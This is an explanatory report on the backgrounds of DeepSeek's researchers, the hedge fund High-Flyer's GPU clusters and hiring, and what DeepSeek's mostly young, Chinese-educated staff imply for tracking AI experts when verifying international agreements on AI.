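# DeepSeek's young, Chinese-educated staff and what they mean for tracking AI experts

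## Why it matters where DeepSeek's researchers came from

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng formed it in 2023 out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund he had co-founded, and High-Flyer was its only funder for the first years. Outside money came later. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, put that autumn's funding round, backed by the internet group Tencent, at $12 billion or more. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out its working at length before it answers. R1 performed at roughly the level of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model released a few months earlier, and its release unsettled the stock market.

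Most of the argument that followed was about chips, costs and data, but the staff were at least as surprising. Earlier the same month, the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) had said that China graduated more people with AI-relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates than the United States did, while the United States still produced a larger share of the top researchers and housed the top labs. On that view, a team of recent Chinese graduates should not have produced a model like R1, yet Liang said he had such a team. In July 2024 an interviewer asked him about a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, that DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards". Liang replied that there were no wizards. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the interview, he described the staff as mostly fresh graduates of top universities, doctoral students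 in their fourth or fifth year, and some people a few years out of university.

The researchers' backgrounds matter because one way to police an international agreement on AI depends on knowing who can train a model like DeepSeek's. A government can monitor those people if they all work, or used to work, at a handful of companies, but it will miss some of them if a hedge fund can hire students and let them work out how to do it.

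### What the skill consists of

Training a large language model has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, a neural network (in effect a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments slightly more probable. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly but is not yet much good at following instructions or working through a hard problem.

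The second stage trains the model further with rewards. The model produces answers to a problem, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. DeepSeek made R1 this way from V3, its general-purpose model.

None of this is secret in outline. The difficulty lies in a long series of choices: which text to use and in what proportions, how to arrange the network, how to keep a run stable and the chips busy, and which early results to believe. Early results are hard to judge because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes, practitioners report that many ideas which do well in small experiments do badly at full size. Finding out which ones will still work takes larger, more expensive experiments.

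Liang put a rough price on being less good at all this. In the 2024 interview he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because of weaker model structure and training, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data. Two times two is four, so the same result cost four times the computing. (This was a founder's guess, and he gave no workings.)

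Closing such a gap depends in large part on tacit know-how, practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by working beside someone who has it. Liang treated it as DeepSeek's main asset. When asked what protected a company that published its methods, he pointed to colleagues who "accumulate know-how" as they work. He said that there are no secrets in technology, but that replication takes time and money.

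If the skill passes from person to person, the obvious place to look for it is where people have practiced it longest, at the frontier labs. These are the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their day, narrowly defined as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Employers have behaved as though the skill were concentrated there. In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a "superintelligence" lab and hired researchers away from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the bidding as a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" would make the decisive breakthroughs (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*).

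Both reports date from half a year after R1, so DeepSeek's success had evidently not persuaded American employers that fresh graduates were good enough. The employers may have been right, for their own purposes. Altman was talking about breakthroughs, which means doing something first. DeepSeek's achievement is easier to describe as a near-frontier model, one that matches what the best models could do some months earlier. People who build such a model already know that it is possible, and often know roughly how someone else did it.

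### People as evidence

The idea of an international agreement to limit AI development is less fringe than it was. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). In September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. The United States and China still disagreed over whether the technology needed global guardrails at all (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

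If two states agreed to limits on AI, each would want proof that the other was complying, because a state that held back while its rival carried on in secret would lose ground. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to accept any limits unless they can check on each other.

Chips are the natural thing to check because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

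Chip inspections leave a gap because research can run on very little hardware. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 on less computing capacity than eight H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick. No known method would reliably find every cluster of that size. A covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties to an agreement, could therefore do much of its research without chip inspectors detecting it, and would need large numbers of chips only to train a large model.

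Checking compliance would still need people, at least for now. People-based verification includes knowing where the experts work. Baker and colleagues describe three forms of it: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They also describe three technical methods that rely on chips or on devices attached to them. The people-based forms all rely on large groups being bad at keeping secrets, and large models are built by large groups. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the developers' own papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini.

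These methods are also quick to set up, since nobody has to invent or install new hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. It is much less clear how well they would work. A determined state could give the research to a small, thoroughly vetted team and keep it under surveillance. The team can get smaller as AI systems take over more of the research, and Scher expects them to be doing much of it by the time any agreement comes into force.

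DeepSeek's hiring makes little difference to most of these methods. A whistleblower programme can work with anyone inside the project, and a 25-year-old in a first job can report a violation as well as an OpenAI veteran, and perhaps better, because they have less to lose. The same is true of interviews, provided the inspectors know whom to interview. Researchers' backgrounds matter when a government uses career histories to decide where to look.

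### What alumni-based tracking needs

Alumni-based tracking is the form of people-based verification that relies most on career histories. It means watching the current and former staff of frontier labs and treating their movements as a warning sign. If a dozen people who had run large training jobs at OpenAI or Google DeepMind left within a few months for vaguely described posts in the same city, an intelligence service would want to know why.

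For the absence of such a signal to be reassuring, three things have to be true:

1. The skill of training the most capable models is concentrated in the frontier labs.
2. A government can draw up a list of the people who have it.
3. Nobody can build a dangerous model without at least some of the people on that list.

The hiring war of 2025 is decent evidence that know-how is concentrated, though it shows only that employers believed this. Know-how also leaks in many ways. The research group Epoch AI mentions gossip between researchers, moves from richer labs to poorer ones, and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs also followed OpenAI into reasoning models after o1. There may also be a "four minute mile" effect, in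 which labs put serious effort into something once another lab has shown that it can be done.

Drawing up the list looks feasible, since the labs have published many of the names themselves, but the published names do not exactly match the people with the skill. Baker and colleagues caution that companies define "contributor" inconsistently, and their figure for GPT-4 leaves out staff at Microsoft, whose cloud division supported the training. A government could add anyone it was unsure about, but each addition would weaken the warning sign, because more of the moves it tracked would be ordinary job changes. Scher's own proposal goes beyond the alumni of three companies to cover anyone with the relevant expertise and resources, and it names DeepSeek, alongside OpenAI, as an organisation that inspectors would already know about.

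DeepSeek is mainly relevant to whether anyone can build advanced AI without the people on the list. Its history can't show whether a secret project would have stayed secret, because the company published papers and gave its models away. But it can show whether tracking the people on the list would have given warning. A government that in 2023 watched only the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have learned nothing about DeepSeek until its models came out, if none of those staff had joined the company.

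One such case refutes the claim that nobody can, but it doesn't show that many others could. DeepSeek had advantages that most imitators would lack, including High-Flyer's reserve of 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. In July 2026, Liang told investors that China's gap with the United States in AI was mainly one of resources, not talent, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). He was raising money, which gave him reasons to say so. But if he is right, tracking chips would reveal a project like his sooner than tracking people.

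### Four claims about the staff

Accounts of DeepSeek tend to conflate four claims about its researchers: that they are young, studied in China, never worked abroad, and never worked at a frontier lab. Only the last is directly relevant to alumni-based tracking.

Youth is the weakest guide of all, because the frontier labs also employ many young people. A note in ChinaTalk's translation describes a researcher with only a year and a half in the field whom a colleague in the industry counted among the most important people behind Gemini. Young researchers are not necessarily inexperienced, either. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) dispute that DeepSeek's team was untested, because its members had respectable publication records. Of the 211 authors whose records they could trace, half had at least 249 citations. This is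 a fair correction, but citations measure academic standing, and a widely cited researcher may never have worked on a large training run.

A Chinese education is much better documented. Of the 201 authors whose affiliations Zegart and Johnston could establish, 197 had at some point belonged to a Chinese institution. This is the important number for a government that wants to talk about competition in higher education, but it is nearly useless for tracking AI experts. A degree from a Beijing university doesn't prevent someone from working at OpenAI, and a watchlist of everyone with a Chinese degree in an AI-related subject would be far too long to serve as a warning.

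Whether researchers have worked abroad is more relevant, because the frontier labs do their research outside China, and somebody who never left is very unlikely to have worked at one. Zegart and Johnston found that 111 authors, a little over half, had spent their entire careers at Chinese institutions, and Liang said the team behind V2, the model released in May 2024, included nobody who had returned from overseas. But time abroad does not show that someone worked at a frontier lab or learned how one trains its models. The 49 authors with some American affiliation had ties to 65 institutions in 26 states, including universities, hospitals and non-profit bodies as well as technology companies, and 31 of the 49 had spent just one year in the country.

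The claim that matters therefore needs separate evidence, and author counts are a poor source for it. Zegart and Johnston took their affiliations from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, which could miss an engineer's two years at a frontier lab if the engineer published nothing there. Company names can also be too broad to help. Google is among the current American affiliations in their data, but many Google employees have never worked for Google DeepMind. A list of frontier-lab alumni, meanwhile, could leave out researchers who learned a good deal at other large corporate labs doing serious AI work, such as Microsoft Research Asia and the research arms of Nvidia and Alibaba.

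## High-Flyer, 2015 to 2023: the hedge fund that supplied the money, chips and first engineers

Some of DeepSeek's first engineers came from High-Flyer. The firm would not have been on even a broad watchlist of AI labs, because its business was trading shares. Liang grew up in Zhanjiang, on China's southern coast, entered Zhejiang University at 17 to study electronics, and left with a master's degree in 2010. He had never studied or worked outside mainland China, according to a Bloomberg profile that TechCentral republished in January 2025.

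Liang and two classmates began trading Chinese shares in 2008. *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025) dates Liang's first investment firm, Jacobi, to 2013 and High-Flyer to 2015. None of the three had worked abroad or for a trading institution. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with Liang for the Chinese business outlet Waves, reported that almost every other top Chinese quantitative fund had founders who had worked at American or European hedge funds.

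So Liang did in finance roughly what he later did in AI. He built one of the leading firms in a field imported from the United States, with people who had not learned it at the established firms. Anyone looking for a Chinese competitor by tracking alumni of Wall Street's quantitative funds would have missed High-Flyer.

### How the fund traded

In a quantitative fund, a program decides what to buy and sell. In an August 2019 speech to an industry audience, which Geopolitechs later translated, Liang said that the "portfolio manager" at such a firm is a cluster of servers and that the people it needs are programmers and researchers.

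The older way to write such a program is to find as many factors as possible and combine them by a fairly simple formula. Factors are measurable features of a share that help to predict its return, such as its recent price movement or trading volume. Machine learning instead fits the combination to past data and can pick up relationships that a simple formula misses. For example, a jump in price might mean one thing when trading is heavy and the opposite when it is light. High-Flyer started with price and volume factors in 2015, tried machine learning in 2016 and built it into its products in 2018. Liang said in the speech that by 2017 new factors had become very hard to find and that AI then gradually replaced the old approach across the industry.

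The fund grew very quickly, managing more than 90 billion yuan (over $12 billion) at its peak in 2021. That December it apologised to investors for heavy losses and said that its AI had mistimed some trades. Its assets later shrank by more than a third, but by then it had already bought most of what DeepSeek would need.

### From one card to 10,000

Liang told Yu that the computing had grown gradually, from a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip developers use to train neural networks, to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. High-Flyer rented space in a commercial data centre until it had a few hundred GPUs, then started building its own server rooms.

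Most of these chips went into two clusters. High-Flyer set up an AI company in 2019 and built Fire-Flyer 1, with 1,100 GPUs, for about 200 million yuan. Two years later it built Fire-Flyer 2, with roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, for 1 billion yuan. High-Flyer bought the A100s before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

Trading does not explain a purchase of this size. Liang said that a few cards would have been enough for pure quantitative investing and that his main motive was curiosity about what AI could do. That explanation may owe something to hindsight, but people around him were puzzled at the time. One business partner, whom Lazarus quotes from the Financial Times, remembered "a very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted 10,000 chips to train his own models. Liang could explain the plan only by saying that it would change the game.

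Liang also said that OpenAI's GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that AI would need a great deal of computing. This is probably true, but he seems to have been only partly prepared for how that computing would be used, because the engineers did not design Fire-Flyer 2 around language models. In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, the engineers' account of the cluster, An, Bi and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose its chips for ordinary deep learning. Most popular models of that kind had fewer than a billion adjustable weights, while large language models have tens of billions or more.

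### What the engineers built

Nvidia sells the A100 both in its own DGX servers, where fast links called NVLink connect all eight chips directly, and as a cheaper card that plugs into a standard slot (PCIe) in an ordinary server. High-Flyer bought the cards and put eight in each of about 1,250 servers. An and colleagues report that each server did the basic arithmetic of deep learning at 83 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's, for 60 per cent of the price. With savings on the network, the whole cluster cost about half as much as the Nvidia equivalent.

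The difficulty was communication between chips. When many chips train one model together, each usually works on a different slice of the data and calculates adjustments to the model's weights. Before the next step, the cluster has to add up these adjustments and send the total back to every chip. Without fast links, this takes so long that expensive chips sit idle.

Nvidia's standard software for the job ran badly on High-Flyer's servers. The engineers consulted AMD, which made the servers' main processors, and Nvidia, and traced the trouble to a feature that those processors lacked. They then wrote a replacement, HFReduce, which works as follows:

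1. Each GPU copies its adjustments into the server's main memory while it carries on calculating.
2. The server's main processor adds up the eight sets.
3. The servers exchange their sums over the network, in a branching pattern that keeps the traffic manageable.
4. Each server passes the grand total back to its GPUs.

In the engineers' tests, HFReduce moved data between servers at 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's software. Training an image-recognition network took half as long as with the standard tools. The comparison somewhat favors HFReduce because Nvidia's software ran on hardware that suited it poorly, but a team using cheap hardware had to solve this problem.

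Much of the remaining work went into keeping the machine running. The engineers wrote a file system (3FS) that could feed data to thousands of chips at once, and a scheduler that could pause one job to make room for another and kept the GPUs 99 per cent occupied. Long training runs saved their state every five minutes, so a breakdown erased only a few minutes' work. The engineers also tested every server weekly, because some chips made mistakes that their built-in checks missed, and a few wrong numbers could ruin a run without any obvious sign of a fault.

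This know-how was largely tacit. An and colleagues have since published much of it, but in 2021 a newcomer could not have looked up why a training run kept failing on that particular mix of parts.

### What carried over to language models

The cluster work carried over most directly. DeepSeek trained its early language models on Fire-Flyer 2, which first needed changes. Unlike a small network, a large language model doesn't fit in one chip's memory and has to be split across many chips, which constantly exchange data. The designers had left room for NVLink connectors between pairs of cards and added them when they turned to language models. The connectors accounted for about 43 per cent of the GPU errors that the engineers recorded over a year.

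Writing fast numerical code is useful in both fields because a program that wastes half of a chip's time doubles the cost of every experiment.

Experimental discipline also carries over from trading to AI research, though this is harder to document. A quantitative researcher tests a trading rule on past data, where chance patterns are easy to find, and then learns from live trading whether the rule works. In his 2019 speech, Liang said that High-Flyer's performance was compared with that of rival funds every week, and that clients telephoned as soon as it fell behind. People who have worked like that are probably slow to trust a good early result, and language-model researchers need the same caution. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025), which covers Chinese quantitative funds' involvement in AI, reports that the funds' founders tend to see their firms as data-driven research organisations and AI as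 a natural extension of the work.

Other parts of the job had little or no counterpart at a fund. Share prices come in tidy columns of numbers, but developers of a language model have to collect text from many places, clean it, remove duplicates and mix it in the right proportions. A fund has no particular reason to learn how to design a network that handles long documents efficiently, and even less reason to learn post-training, the second, reward-based stage of training.

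Liang seems to have seen the balance similarly. In the 2023 interview he counted High-Flyer's computing power and engineers as "half the chips", presumably meaning gambling chips. He expected published papers and open code to supply much of the rest, at least for copying others' work, but thought original research would take many more experiments and better people.

### Hiring at the fund

High-Flyer was already hiring inexperienced people when it only traded shares. Liang told Yu that the fund recruited for ability over experience, and that people at most a year or two out of university held most of its core technical posts. He reasoned that an experienced person will say at once how to do something, while an inexperienced one has to keep trying until they find an answer that fits the present situation.

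Liang's best examples came from sales. One of the fund's two main salespeople had traded German machinery, and the other had written software for a brokerage. Neither knew the industry or had contacts in it. By Liang's account, they achieved nothing in the first year and began to get results in the second, and High-Flyer became perhaps the only large Chinese fund of its kind able to sell directly to clients.

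The empty first year matters most here because hiring beginners works only if an employer can afford to wait for them. High-Flyer could, because it was profitable and set no sales targets. Inexperience was not a strict requirement, however. Liang said that the fund did not deliberately avoid experienced people, and in 2023 a rival sued it, unsuccessfully, for hiring one of the rival's employees.

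### The founding of DeepSeek

High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In May it named the new organisation DeepSeek and made it independent of the fund. Hiring had started at the end of 2022, as ChatGPT became popular. Lazarus attributes the move partly to regulatory pressure on quantitative trading. That pressure may have affected the timing, but Liang had bought the chips two years earlier, when the fund was at its peak.

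Liang looked for outside money but did not get it. He told Yu that many venture capitalists had doubts about funding research because they needed to sell their stakes eventually and wanted products soon. Caixin quotes a similar industry complaint that Chinese investors prefer simple business models. High-Flyer therefore paid for DeepSeek out of its research budget and let it use the cluster. The fund was also giving hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity, and he said it could redirect some of that if necessary.

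The arrangement was cheaper than it looks because the fund had already paid for the hardware, the most expensive item. Liang estimated that electricity and maintenance cost only about 1 per cent of the hardware's cost per year. By July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's translation of his second interview, he was saying that money had never been the problem and that the problem was the American ban on advanced chips.

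It is much harder to establish which people moved across, apart from Liang himself. He said in 2023 that High-Flyer would lend DeepSeek some staff at first because the new company was short of people, but he gave no names or numbers. The best evidence is An and colleagues' paper, which lists 52 authors, including Liang, all under DeepSeek's name. They thank colleagues at both companies for four years of work on Fire-Flyer 2. DeepSeek was only 15 months old at the time, so most of that work must have happened at the fund, and several dozen in-house developers had written the software. Some of the 52 must therefore have come from High-Flyer, but the list does not show which, and others may have joined later.

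### Was the fund a substitute for a frontier lab?

High-Flyer gave the engineers who ran its cluster much of the experience that OpenAI or Google DeepMind gives its staff. Before DeepSeek existed, they had spent two years or more keeping thousands of chips in use, on a machine of a size that very few organisations would have let a recent graduate run. Liang's claim that his core team started without experience of quantitative trading may be accurate, but by 2023 they were no longer beginners at large-scale computing.

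The comparison is much weaker for the people who designed and trained the models. A new researcher at a frontier lab works beside colleagues who have trained large language models before, and learns from them which ideas failed and were never published. Nobody at High-Flyer could pass on that kind of experience in 2022. The fund could give its staff chips and the time to make their own mistakes. Students who joined DeepSeek after its founding had not been at the fund.

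Other funds may be able to do something similar. Caixin reports that Ubiquant, another Chinese quantitative fund, is also working on the expensive first stage of training. In February 2025 researchers there co-wrote a paper reporting that they had reproduced R1, though DeepSeek had already published its method. DeepSeek's origins are still unusual, even in China. Tech Buzz China's *LIANG Wenfeng (梁文锋)* (2026), an entry in a directory of Chinese AI researchers, describes Liang as the only chief executive of a major Chinese AI company with no background in an American lab.

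Engineers also gain experience from years of work on a private cluster, but a list of frontier-lab alumni would not have shown it. A list of people who had run very large clusters, in any industry, might have. Yu reported, citing the Chinese outlet Caijing Eleven, that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs when DeepSeek was founded. High-Flyer was one of them, so a government compiling such a list would have had very few employers to check.

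## Whom DeepSeek hired, 2023 to 2024

High-Flyer could lend DeepSeek engineers who knew how to run thousands of chips, but the new company still needed people to design and train language models. In May 2023, Yu told Liang that some investors thought the suitable people might all be at places like OpenAI and Facebook's AI research lab, and asked whether he would recruit overseas. Liang didn't rule this out, but said that a company with short-term goals is right to look for people who already have experience. Over a longer period, he thought, basic ability, creativity and love of the work matter more, and China had plenty of candidates with those qualities.

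### Liang's claims

In July 2024, Liang said V2 was the work of recent graduates and late-stage doctoral students, none of whom had returned from overseas. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (Yao 2026) reproduces his Chinese wording, which is slightly stronger than ChinaTalk's English translation because the translators added "mostly". The original also describes the doctoral students as interns.

The remark about returnees covers only one model. It rules out people who came back to China from abroad, such as someone with a doctorate from Texas, but the team could still have included someone who had spent ten years at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, since that job was in China.

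Liang gave several reasons for preferring beginners. He thought so few Chinese companies did difficult original work that most good Chinese researchers never had a chance to show what they could do, and so were undervalued. He also thought young people were more confident and more willing to devote themselves to something without asking what they would get out of it.

Liang made these claims as an employer, and they suited his interests. In 2023 DeepSeek was a little-known offshoot of a hedge fund and would have struggled to hire from OpenAI even if it had wanted to. Liang himself admitted that the top 50 people in the field might not be in China. He was also still recruiting, and telling students in an interview that experience hardly matters and that DeepSeek works on the hardest problems was a very good way to attract them.

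DeepSeek does not publish a staff list with starting dates and previous employers, which would answer most questions about whom it hired. Outsiders have to rely on accounts from people who worked at or dealt with the company, and on the public career histories of researchers credited on its papers.

### Getting in

Chi Yu joined DeepSeek as a research intern in July 2023, when he was a first-year doctoral student at a leading Chinese university and so even less experienced than the people Liang described. He told China Newsweek, for its article *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026), that he had gone through three interviews and an online written test with very hard questions. He was drawn by Liang's offer to let the staff work out from scratch how to build a large model. Chi stayed for a year and remembers that many of his colleagues were also students or recent graduates. His account is the best independent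 support for Liang's description, though it comes from one person who clearly liked working there.

A headhunter told Zhou Xinyu of the Chinese outlet 36Kr, whose report KrASIA published in English, that DeepSeek's upper limit was around three to five years of experience and that it often rejected people with more than eight years outright. Xinmin Weekly (2025) describes a slightly looser rule, that candidates with more than five years of experience had to be exceptional. Both reports may well rely on the same headhunter, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

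Because candidates had so little work history, DeepSeek looked at their competition results and papers. Outside partners told Zhou that the company usually ruled out anyone whose best competition result was below a gold medal. One CV that circulated online listed a degree from Peking University, three gold medals from the main international programming contest for university teams, and six research papers. In CNBC's *China's DeepSeek has taken the world by storm*, another headhunter described much the same criteria.

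DeepSeek did not require a doctorate. Peking University says a former captain of its supercomputing team, who has a bachelor's degree, now prepares pre-training data at DeepSeek. Zhou also mentions a physicist who had taught themselves the subject and an operations engineer who had been a complete novice.

Doctoral students usually joined DeepSeek through internships. DeepSeekMath, an early 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, had three core authors who worked on it as doctoral interns, according to KrASIA. All three were also core contributors to R1 a year later, according to the list College Towns compiled for *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* So at least some of the internships led to a longer stay, and the interns were doing central work from the start.

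People chosen in this way had held few jobs but were not otherwise beginners. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney told Times Higher Education, in *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025), that many of the staff had worked on national AI projects at labs in Tsinghua and Peking universities. A doctoral student in such a lab has usually spent several years running experiments and reading the same papers as everyone else in the field, but lacks practice at a scale that no university can afford.

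Some of the early team had also worked at High-Flyer first. Zhou reports that the fund had nearly 100 AI engineers when DeepSeek launched in May 2023, and puts DeepSeek's own staff at about 150. If most of those engineers moved to DeepSeek, they made up more of its early staff than new recruits did. One documented case is Chong Ruan, who took a master's degree at Peking University and, according to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), had been with the group since its hedge-fund days.

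DeepSeek paid its researchers well. An insider told Zhou that their salaries matched and often exceeded those at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Chi would not name a figure but said that he earned more than many of his peers elsewhere. College Towns quotes the analyst Dylan Patel on alleged offers of more than $1.3 million to promising candidates. Such offers, if real, were almost certainly not typical. Liang liked to say that his staff cared more about research than money. That may be true, but they did not have to accept lower pay to do research at DeepSeek.

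### A research group with two ranks

The research team had only two levels, Liang and everyone else. LabIndex compares it to a large university lab, with Liang closer to a doctoral supervisor than a chief executive and no deputy beneath him. DeepSeek could keep its research team this simple partly because High-Flyer handled much of the other work. CNBC's sources said that DeepSeek mostly shared its senior management, human resources, operations and finance staff with the fund.

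Liang told Yu in 2024 that he did not assign roles in advance. People came with their own ideas, brought in colleagues when they ran into a problem, and could use any number of chips from the training cluster without asking anyone. If an idea looked promising, the company put a team on it, as it did when a young researcher proposed a more efficient design for one part of the network.

Chi's year at DeepSeek fits this description. He specialized in reinforcement learning (training with rewards), which nobody at the company was working on when he arrived. Chi says Liang told him, "You teach me reinforcement learning." As an intern, Chi built the first version of the software for it alone, and Liang assigned more researchers to the work once the software ran.

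The freedom to use chips was a real advantage. Fire-Flyer 2 had about 10,000 A100s, or about 67 for each person on a staff of 150. An H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A100, so each person's share equaled more than 20 H100s. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 on only eight H100s. The average overstates what people could use during a big training run, which would have taken much of the cluster for weeks, but Chi also remembers each person having a very large amount of computing, which few doctoral students anywhere had.

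DeepSeek set no performance targets either, and this seems to have lasted. In *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't*, Royle (2026) quotes Liang as saying that assigned work should take up no more than half of an employee's time. Royle says Liang was speaking to staff, but the quotations appear to come from the transcript Yao examined of a meeting with investors in May 2026. Yao could not find the original recording, but a firm that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript's contents to a Chinese newspaper. In November 2026, PEdaily, a Chinese outlet that covers private investment, reported in *DeepSeek无人创业* that the research team still had only two levels, though the company had grown to several hundred people.

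Liang exaggerated when he told the investors that "no one manages them". The young staff had a great deal of freedom to choose what to try, but he followed all their work closely. LabIndex describes three groups, for model design, infrastructure and data, each with a few dozen people, and says that Liang attended every group's meetings. Chi remembers him at the weekly reviews, picking out the points he thought important and asking about them repeatedly. A former employee told the South China Morning Post that Liang sometimes proposed solutions himself (report carried by The Korea Times, 2025).

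A flat organisation also makes it harder for an outsider to work out who matters. An intelligence analyst can start with job titles at a company that has department heads and chief scientists, but DeepSeek used few titles. OpenAI also uses few, and Zhou notes that everyone on its technical side is a "member of technical staff".

### The 172 researchers

The broadest check on the staff's age and education in this period is a press analysis of 172 researchers who contributed to three generations of DeepSeek's models (the original DeepSeek LLM, V2, and V3 with R1). According to LabIndex's English summary, more than 70 per cent were under 30, and more than 70 per cent held only a bachelor's or master's degree. LabIndex adds that DeepSeek almost never hired experienced professionals before 2025.

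This is good support for what Liang said about age. It also fits the headhunters' rule, because someone who finishes a master's degree at 25 has five years of experience at 30. But the summary omits how the analysts established people's ages, and whether they used ages at the time of the work or a year or more later. If they used later ages, the staff were even younger when they built the models.

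The figure for degrees needs more care because DeepSeek employed a number of doctoral students. Someone with "no doctorate" could be a 22-year-old with a bachelor's degree or a researcher a few months from finishing a thesis. R1's core contributors were also better qualified on paper than the rest. College Towns lists doctorates for seven of the 18 and master's degrees for five, and could not establish the degrees of the other six. Even if none of those six had a doctorate, the share with doctorates would be 39 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent among the 172.

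More than 70 per cent of 172 is at least 121 people, so up to 51 could have been 30 or older. Even a few experienced people could have trained many of the younger staff. Junxiao Song is an example of an experienced researcher. According to *Junxiao Song*, a profile on the website of Song's former supervisor, Daniel Palomar, Song completed a doctorate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2015, eight years before DeepSeek was founded, and later proposed the reward-based training method used for nearly all of DeepSeek's models.

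The analysis does not cover where people had worked before. A 29-year-old could have spent five years at a large company, and in China that company might well have been American.

### People from Microsoft and Nvidia

After R1 came out, some accounts claimed more about the staff than Liang had. Xinmin Weekly wrote that he had not poached engineers from large companies or overseas technology firms. But CNBC found from LinkedIn profiles that a number of the staff had degrees from top American universities and experience at Nvidia or Microsoft. CNBC did not name them or say how many there were, but other sources name several people with such ties.

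The clearest exception is Yu Wu, one of R1's core contributors. Asia Times reports that Wu was an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research lab in China, from 2013 to 2019, and for most of that time was also a doctoral student at Beihang University under a Microsoft supervisor. Wu then joined the lab's staff and left as a senior researcher in September 2023 for DeepSeek, where Wu went on to lead the post-training team. Wu had about four years of experience by the headhunters' rule, well under its ceiling, but had spent ten years in a large corporate AI lab if the internship is counted.

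Daya Guo, another core contributor to R1, is harder to classify. Guo took a doctorate in a joint programme between Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft Research Asia, interned at the Microsoft lab from 2017 to 2023, and joined DeepSeek a month or two after finishing. Guo was, in Liang's terms, a new graduate from a Chinese university with no time abroad, but had also worked beside Microsoft's researchers for almost six years, mainly on language models for program code.

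The other named cases are slighter:

| Researcher | Earlier corporate lab | Nature of the tie | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu Wu | Microsoft Research Asia | Intern, then employee for four years | Asia Times |
| Daya Guo | Microsoft Research Asia | Joint doctorate and internship | Asia Times |
| Zhenda Xie | Microsoft Research Asia | Internship during a Tsinghua doctorate, with a Microsoft scientist as adviser | Asia Times |
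| Zizheng Pan | Nvidia | Internship; doctorate from Monash University in Australia | College Towns |
| Zhibin Gou, Zhihong Shao | Microsoft Research Asia | Papers written with one of its researchers | Asia Times |

Only one of the six is known to have held a staff job at the lab in question. Joint papers are weak evidence of a close connection, since academics may barely know their co-authors. Long internships are much stronger evidence, because long-term interns sit in the same meetings as the staff and hear about the same failed experiments. Xie's and Guo's internships each lasted about five years or longer.

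Pan's case also contradicts the popular version of the claim about returnees, in which nobody at DeepSeek had been abroad. Pan and Xingchao Liu, who has a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin, both appear on the paper for VL2. This doesn't contradict what Liang said in July 2024, because VL2, which handles images as well as text, is a different and later model than V2. The popular version also conflicts with Zegart and Johnston's finding that nearly a quarter of the authors had some experience at American institutions. College Towns found that all of R1's core contributors whose education it could trace had studied in China, one of them, Song, in Hong Kong.

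### How much Microsoft Research Asia contributed

The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions* that it was no coincidence that several of DeepSeek's top engineers had developed their skills at Microsoft's lab, because the company had been training Chinese AI researchers for decades.

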